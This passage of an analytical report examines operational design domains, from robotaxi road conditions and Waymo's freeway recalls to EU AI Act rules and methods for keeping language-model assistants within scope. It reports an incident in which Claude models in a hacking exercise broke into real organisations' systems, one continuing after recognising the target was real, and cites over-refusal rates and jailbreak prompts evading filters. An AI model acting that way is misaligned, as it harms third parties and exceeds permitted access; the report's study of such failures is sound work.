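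The uncertainty is then about which micro-ODD the car is in. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, it leaves a gap 17 metres too short, and the proof for dry roads does not apply. A cautious car that cannot tell whether the road is wet or dry should stay 38 metres behind the vehicle ahead. The surface can also change while the car is braking, which the researchers describe as especially difficult.

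*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) uses micro-ODDs to organise testing and represents obstacles as abstract shapes instead of listing every object. It demonstrates the method on a shunting locomotive, which can move only along its track and so has far fewer situations to divide up than a car that can steer.

### What evidence carries over

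A company that adds a micro-ODD doesn't have to repeat every test. A result carries over if the new condition cannot affect what the test measured, and the company should be able to explain why it cannot. For rain at night, the robotaxi's makers might sort their evidence like this:

| Existing evidence | Use for rain at night |
|---|---|
| Braking distance on wet asphalt | Carries over, if temperatures are similar |
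| Street map | Carries over |
| Accuracy of the rain gauge | Carries over |
| Detection of pedestrians and standing water | Repeat |
| Choice of a stopping place | Repeat, because it relies on the cameras |
| Decisions by remote assistants | Repeat with images from rainy nights |

Developers also need evidence about the change from one condition to another, since rain can start at night when a passenger is already on board. They could begin on a few well-lit streets at low speed and add others as results come in. Where they have no results, they should assume the worst. Kodiak, a driverless lorry company, describes a statistical method in which a lack of evidence lowers the safety estimate.

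Moving to a new city can reveal conditions missing from the operational design domain. If every stop sign in the first city is red, engineers have no reason to list the colour of stop signs, and they notice the assumption only when the car encounters a blue one. Before expanding, they therefore need to check which conditions have stayed constant in their data as well as which have varied.

### Waymo's expansion to freeways

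Waymo's freeway service is an example of uneven expansion. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the source for the April to June dates, askhoma's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* for the start of the service, and The Straits Times for the November events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Waymo starts to offer freeway rides |
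| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to update the software |
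| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| Mid-November | California bars Waymo from its freeways after incidents in construction zones, and Waymo halts freeway driving across the United States |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy unfinished |

Waymo said the June recall was needed because some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and some put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car may handle cones and a nearby hazard separately but choose badly when it meets both. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The November recall suggests the update did not cover every case. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed a separate recall that day over people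 directing traffic by hand, and that its driverless fleet had by then grown to 4,488 vehicles. People directing traffic by hand are also on Koopman and Fratrik's list of conditions.

There was little published evidence to support Waymo's return to the freeways in June. Its filing describes the software changes but contains no test results. The company's best-known safety figure, that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, is an average over all its driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closed lanes, with no wrong entries, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could have simulated that many in the nine days between the first update and the return to the freeways, but the filing does not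 include a count.

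## Defining a domain for a general-purpose language model

A robotaxi's makers can start describing its operating domain with roads, weather and speeds, because the car has only one job. A general-purpose language model serves many tasks that its developer has not listed in advance. People use the same model to draft contracts, write software and answer patients' questions, and each use can go wrong differently.

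### Khlaaf's five categories

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risk of a general model is "intractable" to evaluate because the model has so many possible applications. She proposes writing an ODD for each intended use and assessing the risks of that use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular type of aircraft rather than vehicles in general.

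Her ODD has five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | Everyone who builds, uses or is affected by the system | Patients, data labellers, human reviewers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Traits that may expose some people to more harm | Race, age, disability, language |
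| Assets | What the organisation could lose or damage | Data, computing power, money |

Assessors choose an application, work through the other categories and record the hazards they find. One of Khlaaf's own entries concerns software that looks for skin cancer in images:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data does not properly represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Someone uses the software on non-white skin |
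| Application | Human health |
| User | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The software misses a cancer or classifies it as benign |
| Risk rating | 2B |

The 2 stands for "critical", the second-highest of four levels of severity, and the B for "probable", the second-highest of five levels of frequency. Assessors then propose a remedy, such as collecting more images of darker skin, and rate the hazard again. Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, so the B illustrates the format and is not a measured rate.

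The categories are useful because they prompt assessors to ask about people and parts of the system they might otherwise forget. But for a single application they include 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets at the top level, which makes 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations, too many for any team to examine with equal care.

Khlaaf's taxonomy also serves a different purpose from the ISO list of road conditions. A limit such as "rainfall below 2.5 mm/h" specifies the conditions in which a system may operate, whereas the entry "race" records who may be harmed. To turn that hazard into a limit, the developers would have to state the skin tones for which they have evidence that the software works. They might then be tempted to exclude everyone else. A carmaker can exclude snow without treating anyone unfairly, but a hospital that excludes patients with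 dark skin from a diagnostic service harms them in another way, so it is usually better to improve the data.

Khlaaf also argues that a system can be unsafe while doing exactly what its makers intended. Suppose a clinic asks an assistant to fill every free appointment as fast as possible. It does, but the appointments go to patients who are quick with a smartphone, and older patients who call find none left. A domain that lists only the conditions in which the assistant works as intended would not reveal this harm.

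### Usage policies, system cards and intended purpose

Developers of general models usually publish a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. As a domain description, such a policy is permissive, since it allows whatever it does not exclude. Many of its limits also depend on the user's intentions, which may not be clear from the request. For example, a locksmith and a burglar can ask about a lock in the same words.

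A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions, for example, that the card for its model Claude Mythos 5 includes two benchmarks that measure how well language models find new security flaws. These results help people judge what the model could do if misused, but they don't establish the conditions in which a service built on the model is safe.

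The European Union's AI Act has a concept much closer to an ODD, which is a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use intended by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Evidence of the provider's intentions includes its instructions, technical documents and advertising. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The Commission does not consider an exclusion in the terms of service enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote those uses.

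Under the draft guidelines, a provider that fails to exclude high-risk uses can become subject to all the legal duties for a high-risk system. This gives providers a good reason to write limits down, but it doesn't make those limits measurable.

The high-risk uses are limited to those specifically named within eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add that a provider cannot avoid the category simply by requiring a human to approve the system's decisions. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

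The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research explains. The legal definition of such a model requires "significant generality" (quoted in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7*, 2024), so a narrow purpose cannot be the basis for regulating it. Providers of models that pose systemic risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU market) must also evaluate the models, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

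### When a customer becomes a provider

A customer can change what a general-purpose system is for without touching the model. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the official text as amended in July 2026, makes the customer responsible in that case. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a separate threshold for changes to the model itself, based on the computing power used to modify it. For a clinic and the software company that serves it, the rules work roughly like this:

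| Change | Legal result |
|---|---|
| The clinic updates its opening hours | None |
| The clinic starts using a general assistant for a listed high-risk use | The clinic becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| The clinic puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk | The clinic becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| The software company retrains the model with over a third of the computing power of its original training | The company becomes the provider of a new model |

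The second change may take one sentence in the assistant's instructions and no retraining, while the fourth may take months of computing and leave the assistant's purpose unchanged, so neither measure could replace the other.

A clinic that becomes a provider needs to know how the system fails, so Article 25 requires the original provider to share technical documents and known failure modes and to give the clinic access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion protects the original provider but leaves a clinic that ignores it with the least information. A separate rule may still help the clinic, because it requires anyone supplying a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing to provide the necessary information and access.

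### A domain for a clinic's appointment assistant

Suppose a clinic in the EU wants a language model to handle appointments by text message. Its domain could look like this:

| Item | Written limit | Software can check | Only people can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Registered adult patients | Login and date of birth | Whether someone else is using the patient's phone |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Language of the message, in most cases | Whether the patient has understood the reply |
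| Tasks | Book, move or cancel an appointment; no medical advice | Which booking function the assistant uses | Whether a reply amounts to medical advice |
| Data sources | Calendar, opening hours, the patient's own bookings | Which records the assistant opens | Whether the opening hours are correct |
| Tools | Change one booking for the logged-in patient; send a confirmation | Permission for each action | Whether the permissions suit the clinic's work |
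| Consequences | Mistakes that staff can correct before anyone is harmed | How many bookings change | Whether a delay could harm this patient |

The second-to-last column contains the firmest limits. If the assistant has no permission to open another patient's record, an ordinary access control blocks the attempt whatever text the model produces, so engineers can enforce the limit without a theory of how the model works. Similarly, a robotaxi can use its map and clock to check some conditions without relying on its cameras.

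Suppose a registered patient writes in English that he has had chest pain since breakfast and would like the next free appointment. The assistant books him for Thursday. Every software check passes because the user, language, data source and tool are all permitted, but the patient may die before the appointment. Removing more tools would not solve the problem, because the assistant could cause the same harm by telling him that the pain can wait.

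The clinic could add a rule that any message mentioning symptoms goes to a receptionist. A search for words such as "pain" would catch this message but not one from a patient who says an elephant is sitting on his chest. Software can help classify messages, but someone still has to decide what counts as a symptom and check the software's mistakes. The handover is easier than in a car, since a patient can usually wait a minute for a receptionist. After hours there is no receptionist, so the domain also needs a time limit or an instruction to call the emergency number.

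These details also affect how the AI Act classifies the system. Booking appointments is not on the list of high-risk uses, but triage of emergency patients is. If the clinic adds a triage module, the entire system becomes high-risk, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. In an example from the AI Act Service Desk, a system that identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the rule on access to public services, while one that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for a screening falls under it. The clinic's system might therefore come under the rule if its task changed from "find patients who are due a mammogram" to "find patients who qualify for a mammogram".

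The clinic also cannot leave all of this to its software company. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that under the European Commission's transparency guidelines, whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used counts as its deployer, even without technical control. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, the provider has had to make sure since August 2026 that patients know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

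### The environment in which an agent acts

An agent is a system that uses a model to take a series of actions through software tools. Its domain has to include the environment where those actions take effect: which computers and accounts it can reach, who owns them, whether they are real or simulated, and whether anyone can undo the result. Suppose the clinic's software company tells the assistant to cancel 300 appointments on a test copy of the calendar. If the copy is accidentally connected to the live calendar, 300 patients lose their appointments even though the assistant followed its instructions.

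On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind. It had been testing its Claude models' hacking skills in exercises set in fictional environments. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. In six test runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

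The instructions described the environment as a sealed simulation, but it actually included other people's computers. A faulty sensor can cause a similar mismatch in a car, but here the people who wrote the instructions caused it. The models mostly treated the real systems they encountered as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether their goals and behaviour match what people intend).

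That explanation of the cause seems right, but it does not fully excuse the models. One recognised that its target was real and continued. Another considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The third stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The account is also Anthropic's own, and the company was still arranging an independent review when it published the account.

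The six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, so reviewers who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding none of them. It would have been far more effective to test the boundary directly, by having a program outside the agent's control try to reach the internet before each exercise and cancel the exercise if it succeeded. Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A written scope is worth having, but it should not be the only barrier, because the instructions had already contained one false statement about the environment.

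### How far a bounded deployment reaches

Supporters of Khlaaf's approach can argue that bounding each deployment is enough, because a model's ability to write malicious software matters little in a clinic where it can only change appointments. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) similarly distinguishes severity, which testers can study in the model alone, from risk, which depends on actual users, data and institutions. But it proposes both general tests and, after them, tests of the specific application.

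It makes sense to test a model generally before testing each deployment. If general tests show that a model gives confident medical advice when users press it, a clinic using the model knows to test its own assistant for this. Without general tests, every customer would have to discover the weakness independently. General tests also matter when the developer updates the model, because the update can change thousands of deployments on the same day while their written domains stay the same.

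Separate domains can also miss harms that arise from interactions between systems. The clinic's assistant might send appointment details to an insurer's agent, which uses them to set premiums, while both stay within their own limits. The European Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, but this combination may be unintended.

Developers have a different complaint, that a list of approved tasks would remove much of a general assistant's value. Customers buy one because they can't predict what they will ask it next week. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, accepts that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern.

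The complaint is fair for an assistant sold to the public, but weak for the clinic, which didn't need help with contracts or poetry. Even a public assistant can have limits on its actions without being restricted to a list of topics. For example, it could discuss anything but need the user's confirmation before spending money, and have no access to anyone else's accounts. These limits would preserve most of its usefulness, but they wouldn't cover harmful advice, so the developer would need separate evidence about what the assistant tells people.

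The hardest objection to answer is that a released model can cause harm outside any deployer's stated use. The clinic's domain does not stop a fraudster from using the same model elsewhere. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can enforce its usage policy and close the fraudster's account, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), anyone can run a copy without accepting a domain. Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because an airline that buys an aircraft has to operate it within approved limits.

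Someone therefore has to answer for the model as well as for each deployment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers that sign it to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for doing so. Assigning these responsibilities doesn't make the risk tractable or answer Khlaaf's point about the number of applications. But a developer can study a few severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks, without listing every use of its model, and a clinic using the model couldn't do that work for the developer.

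## Testing whether an input lies inside a language model's domain

To enforce the clinic's written limits, software has to decide whether each patient's message falls inside them. A robotaxi's monitor makes this kind of decision by comparing a measurement, such as rainfall, with a limit, such as 2.5 mm/h. But the easily measured properties of text, such as length, barely help in judging whether the assistant should answer.

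### A finite set of strings

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per message, the number of possible full-length messages is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Including shorter messages enlarges the set of possible inputs by only about 0.001 per cent. The set is finite and has an exact boundary, but it contains a question about opening hours, a plea for help with chest pain and a thousand random tokens. It is also far too large to test in full. The possible replies are just as numerous, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) rules out calculating the exact probability of a harmful reply and estimates bounds on it instead.

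Engineers manage the many possible road conditions by dividing each attribute, such as rainfall, into ranges. This works because rain at 2.1 mm/h affects a camera much as rain at 2.2 mm/h does. Text has no such scale, since "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two messages with no words in common can make the same request. Categories such as "medical advice" and "harmless" therefore can't be defined as ranges. The strings that fit each category are scattered among all possible strings, and nobody has a rule that picks them out.

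Developers can bound a model's inputs if they write the inputs themselves. One specification in *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, covers three-turn conversations that draw from a list of seven questions about buying illegal drugs. No question repeats, so there are at most 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences. A certificate for these conversations would be meaningful, but it would not cover questions outside the list.

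### Meaning, context and purpose

A patient's message "Yes, both of them" is a booking request if the assistant has just offered to cancel two appointments, but part of a medical conversation if the patient has just asked about two kinds of tablet. A membership test therefore has to examine the whole exchange, which makes the set of possible inputs even larger.

A correct answer can also be outside the domain. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to explain how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, answering could breach professional or legal rules even if the recommendation is right.

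A topic check can pass an unsuitable answer. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) tested models that answer scientific questions from retrieved documents, some of which came from the wrong field. The larger model drifted off topic in at most 10 per cent of its answers, but an answer could stay on topic while relying on the wrong body of authority. At the clinic, a model might use another hospital's rules to answer a question about fasting before a blood test.

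The user's purpose is even harder to test for. A patient who wants a nurse's last appointment of the day and a man who is stalking her can both ask, in the same words, when she finishes work. Any test that examines only the words must treat them alike. The clinic can refuse to give anyone staff hours, but then the patient loses a useful answer.

### What "out of distribution" can mean

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector doesn't require a definition of medical advice, but it does need a set of familiar inputs, because it measures only how much a new input differs from them. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the simple example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. The developers know what they trained the model to do, so the recipe is clearly unfamiliar.

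A general-purpose model is trained on a large part of the public web, and its developer usually doesn't publish the data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad data has blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets a clean test by using a model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, then adding errors to the test stories. The errors should therefore be new to this model, which can't be assumed for a commercial model.

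After training a general model on web text, developers train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers. This later training teaches the model when to refuse, but it may not include a kind of message that is common on the web. The model has then been trained on many similar texts without learning how the developer wants it to respond to them. "The training distribution" could mean the data from either stage or some mixture of them.

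According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a model's performance can drop abruptly on unfamiliar inputs, such as another language or highly specialised jargon. But an input's unfamiliarity does not show whether it lies outside the clinic's domain. A request for a soup recipe is familiar to the model but outside the domain, and a booking request full of local slang may be unfamiliar but still inside it.

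A developer can also let the assistant answer only when it reports confidence above a threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well such thresholds transfer between question sets. It set them on ARC, a set of school science questions, to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20 per cent, then applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 96 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions and got about half of those wrong. The threshold was valid only for questions like those used to set it, so a developer would first have to know that the new questions were similar.

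### Detecting out-of-scope requests

When a model's training data is unknown, researchers can define its domain by collecting legitimate requests to one service and treating everything else as out of scope. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built a detector that does this before the model starts to reply. Each layer of a language model turns the request into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states, using in-scope requests and a sample of out-of-scope ones, and kept the layer whose classifier best separated the two.

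They set the rejection threshold with *M* further in-scope requests, by much the same ranking argument as in the kernel method for recorded data:

chance of rejecting an in-scope request ≤ *ε* + 1/(*M* + 1)

Here *ε* is the false-rejection rate the developers choose. With *ε* at 5 per cent and 200 requests, the limit is 5.5 per cent. The limit still assumes that the source of requests has not changed, and it does not apply to out-of-scope requests.

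The table compares the linear classifier with a score based on distance from the in-scope hidden states. AUROC is the chance that a random request from the second column scores as more out of scope than a random one from the first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Rejected" is the share of requests from the second column that score above the threshold.

| In scope | Tested on | Linear: AUROC | Linear: rejected | Distance: AUROC | Distance: rejected |
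|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Text from a translation data set | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | The same kinds, reworded | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
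| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

Both methods easily separate distant topics, but the linear classifier did slightly worse than guessing on the two groups of banking requests. The clinic's difficult cases are more like those requests, because "Can I move my appointment?" is in scope and "Is it safe to move my appointment?", a medical question, is not.

The distance score rejected every reworded banking request, although the rewording kept the meaning, and accepted 82 per cent of the requests that were out of scope. A language model had written the reworded versions, so the score may have picked up that model's style. Patients also use language models to write messages, and theirs could be rejected for the same reason.

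The newsgroup row shows why a good AUROC is not enough. The distance score ranked most of the reasoning-test sentences above most newsgroup posts, but all of those sentences scored below the threshold, which was at the level of the few highest-scoring posts.

These results also depend heavily on the set-up. In a separate comparison of detectors, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for the linear method on banking requests, against 0.45 here. The seven models in the study are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. A clinic would have to test the method on its own messages before trusting either figure.

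### Off-topic filters and refused requests

A filter can also compare a message with a written description of the service. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) developed such a filter for the Singapore government's technology agency without using any real conversations. They defined a message as off topic if it is irrelevant to the scope in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off topic, and trained small classifiers on some of these pairs.

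On 17,201 new synthetic pairs, the best classifier caught 99 per cent of the off-topic messages, and 99 per cent of the messages it flagged were off topic. A simpler method that measured the similarity of the two texts in each pair caught only 42 per cent. The ranking of the trained classifiers changed on JailbreakBench, an outside collection that includes prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The classifier that did best on the synthetic pairs caught 68 per cent of those prompts, while one that had caught 95 per cent of the synthetic off-topic messages caught 82 per cent. High scores on synthetic data may partly reflect how GPT-4o writes.

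As with the robotaxi's alarms, many refusals are mistaken when off-topic messages are rare. If 2 per cent of 10,000 messages to the clinic are off-topic, the best classifier would correctly refuse 198 messages and wrongly refuse 98. The clinic can raise the threshold to refuse fewer patients, but more off-topic messages will then get through. Chua and colleagues report typical thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also note that the method becomes meaningless if the system prompt is as broad as "Chat about anything".

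Many developers tell the model what to refuse instead of using a separate filter. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They gave each model the instructions for 21 assistants, including a medical scheduler. Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions in English and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
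|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

A model can easily achieve a high refusal rate by refusing too much. A clinic using GPT-4o mini would turn away about 350 of every 1,000 legitimate requests. Newer models may do better, but the test was also fairly easy. The exam questions had nothing to do with the assistants' work, and the researchers replaced any legitimate question on which their three reviewers disagreed, which removed the borderline cases that a real clinic would receive.

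The researchers also added a reminder after each question for the model to focus on its system prompt. Llama 3.3 then refused 98 per cent of the off-topic questions and still accepted 98 per cent of the legitimate ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused every off-topic question, but its acceptance of legitimate ones fell from 97 to 57 per cent. A developer therefore has to measure both rates again after even a one-sentence change.

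All these rates apply to users who stray off topic by chance, whereas someone trying to evade a filter will search for messages it misses.

### Domain certification

A guarantee against deliberate evasion has to hold for every possible input. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) proposed providing such a guarantee by bounding the probability of each output. Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model to the large one. They train the guide only on text inside the domain, so it gives very low probabilities to text about anything else.

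When a user sends a prompt *x*, the large model proposes a reply *y* of *N* tokens. The system calculates the probability *L*(*y*|*x*) that the large model gives this reply after the prompt, and the probability *G*(*y*) that the guide gives it without seeing the prompt. It sends the reply only if

log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*

where *k* is a limit that the developers choose. If the reply fails the test, the large model proposes another, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer. For any prompt, the probability that the system sends a particular reply *y* is at most

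2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

The bound holds because the system can send *y* only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), and it has at most *T* chances to do so. The guide never receives the prompt, so nothing a user writes can raise the bound.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with replies to which the large model gives a probability of 0.1 per token. Take replies of 10 tokens, a single attempt, and *k* = 2, which allows a ratio of 2² = 4 per token:

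| | Reply inside the domain | Reply outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide, per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token | 2 | 10 |
| Decision | Send | Reject |
| Bound for any prompt | (4 × 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷ | (4 × 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |

To get a forbidden reply past the test, a user has to make the large model unlikely to write it. Suppose a user finds another prompt, after which the large model gives the out-of-domain reply a probability of 0.03 per token. The ratio is now 3, so the reply would pass, but the large model generates it with a probability of 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

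The researchers tried the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With *k* set to reject 10 per cent of genuine in-domain replies, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 per cent of the out-of-domain replies in each test. For the medical system, they also chose limits that would keep every out-of-domain test reply below a given bound, and measured how many biomedical questions the system could still answer correctly:

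| Largest bound for any out-of-domain test reply | Correct and accepted answers |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The mathematics is sound, but the certificate only bounds the probability of each individual reply. This does not guarantee that the assistant stays on topic, because there may be a huge number of ways to word a forbidden answer. In the worked case, suppose that each of the 10 positions has 25 possible tokens, all with a guide probability of 0.01. The bounds for the 25¹⁰ possible replies then add up to (25 × 0.04)¹⁰ = 1, which guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total over all forbidden replies, so they check a finite set of examples.

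The same gap affects their illustration of how to choose a bound. A service with 10 requests a second handles about 315 million a year, and they suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if the operator can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. But that bound applies to only one particular reply. If 1,000 forbidden replies each have this bound, the guarantee weakens to about 315 forbidden replies a year.

The quality of the guide also limits how useful the certificate is. The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't distinguish "Once a year" as a sensible answer about tax returns from the same answer to a question about showering, where it would be bad advice. It may also fail to separate similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as advice to take a tablet with food and advice not to. A response well inside the clinic's domain can still be dangerous, such as "I have booked you for Thursday"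 in reply to a patient with chest pain.

The bound depends on the guide, *k* and *T*, and not on which large model proposes the replies. It still holds after the large model is updated, although the share of legitimate replies that the system rejects may change. But operators need the exact probability of every reply, so they cannot use the method with a rented model that does not supply these probabilities.

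### Menus, approved replies and permissions

The clinic could instead restrict the assistant so much that it no longer needs to decide what free text means:

| Restriction | Example | Claim it supports | What patients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus for input | 8 reasons for a visit, 5 doctors, 60 times, 2 languages | The clinic has tested every possible request | The chance to explain anything that is not on a menu |
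| Approved replies | 40 messages written by staff | Patients receive only wording that staff have checked | Answers to questions that staff did not foresee |
| Limited permissions | One reversible change to the patient's own booking | No message can cause a larger change to the calendar | Help with bigger tasks, such as moving a whole family's appointments |

The menus allow 8 × 5 × 60 × 2 = 4,800 requests, which a computer could test in a few hours. The clinic would have to switch off the randomness in the model's replies or repeat each test many times. An "other" box for free text would bring back all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Without that box, the clinic hardly needs a language model, since ordinary booking software can handle menus.

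A compromise is to let patients write freely and have the model fill in the form, which the patient confirms before the system acts on it. The clinic can then test the booking step exhaustively, and the patient checks whether the model interpreted the message correctly. This keeps much of the convenience of writing freely, but some patients will press "confirm" without reading, and the form still needs a place for symptoms.

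An assistant limited to approved replies can still choose the wrong one. "Your appointment is on Thursday" is harmless in itself but dangerous as the only answer to a message about chest pain. But staff can check each of 40 replies against the worst message it might answer. They could then add a line to every booking confirmation about when to call the emergency number, which they could not reliably do for replies the assistant writes itself.

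Limiting a system's permissions supports the strongest claim about free-text input. The clinic's access controls work for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages if engineers have set them up correctly, but they restrict only the system's actions, and the text it writes can also harm a patient.

Fixed permissions are also less suitable for an agent whose task changes with every request. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studied agents that test the security of computer systems, where the same action may be allowed on one client's server and forbidden on another. Models given only a fixed policy, without the user's request, missed almost all violations. The operator can grant new permissions for each job, but someone then has to turn each request into a precise list of systems and actions, and a mistake in that list changes what the agent is allowed to do.

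A public health assistant can use few of these restrictions. People come to it because they can describe their symptoms in their own words, and the advice that makes it useful can also harm them. Its developer has to rely on filters and sampled conversations for evidence about that advice.
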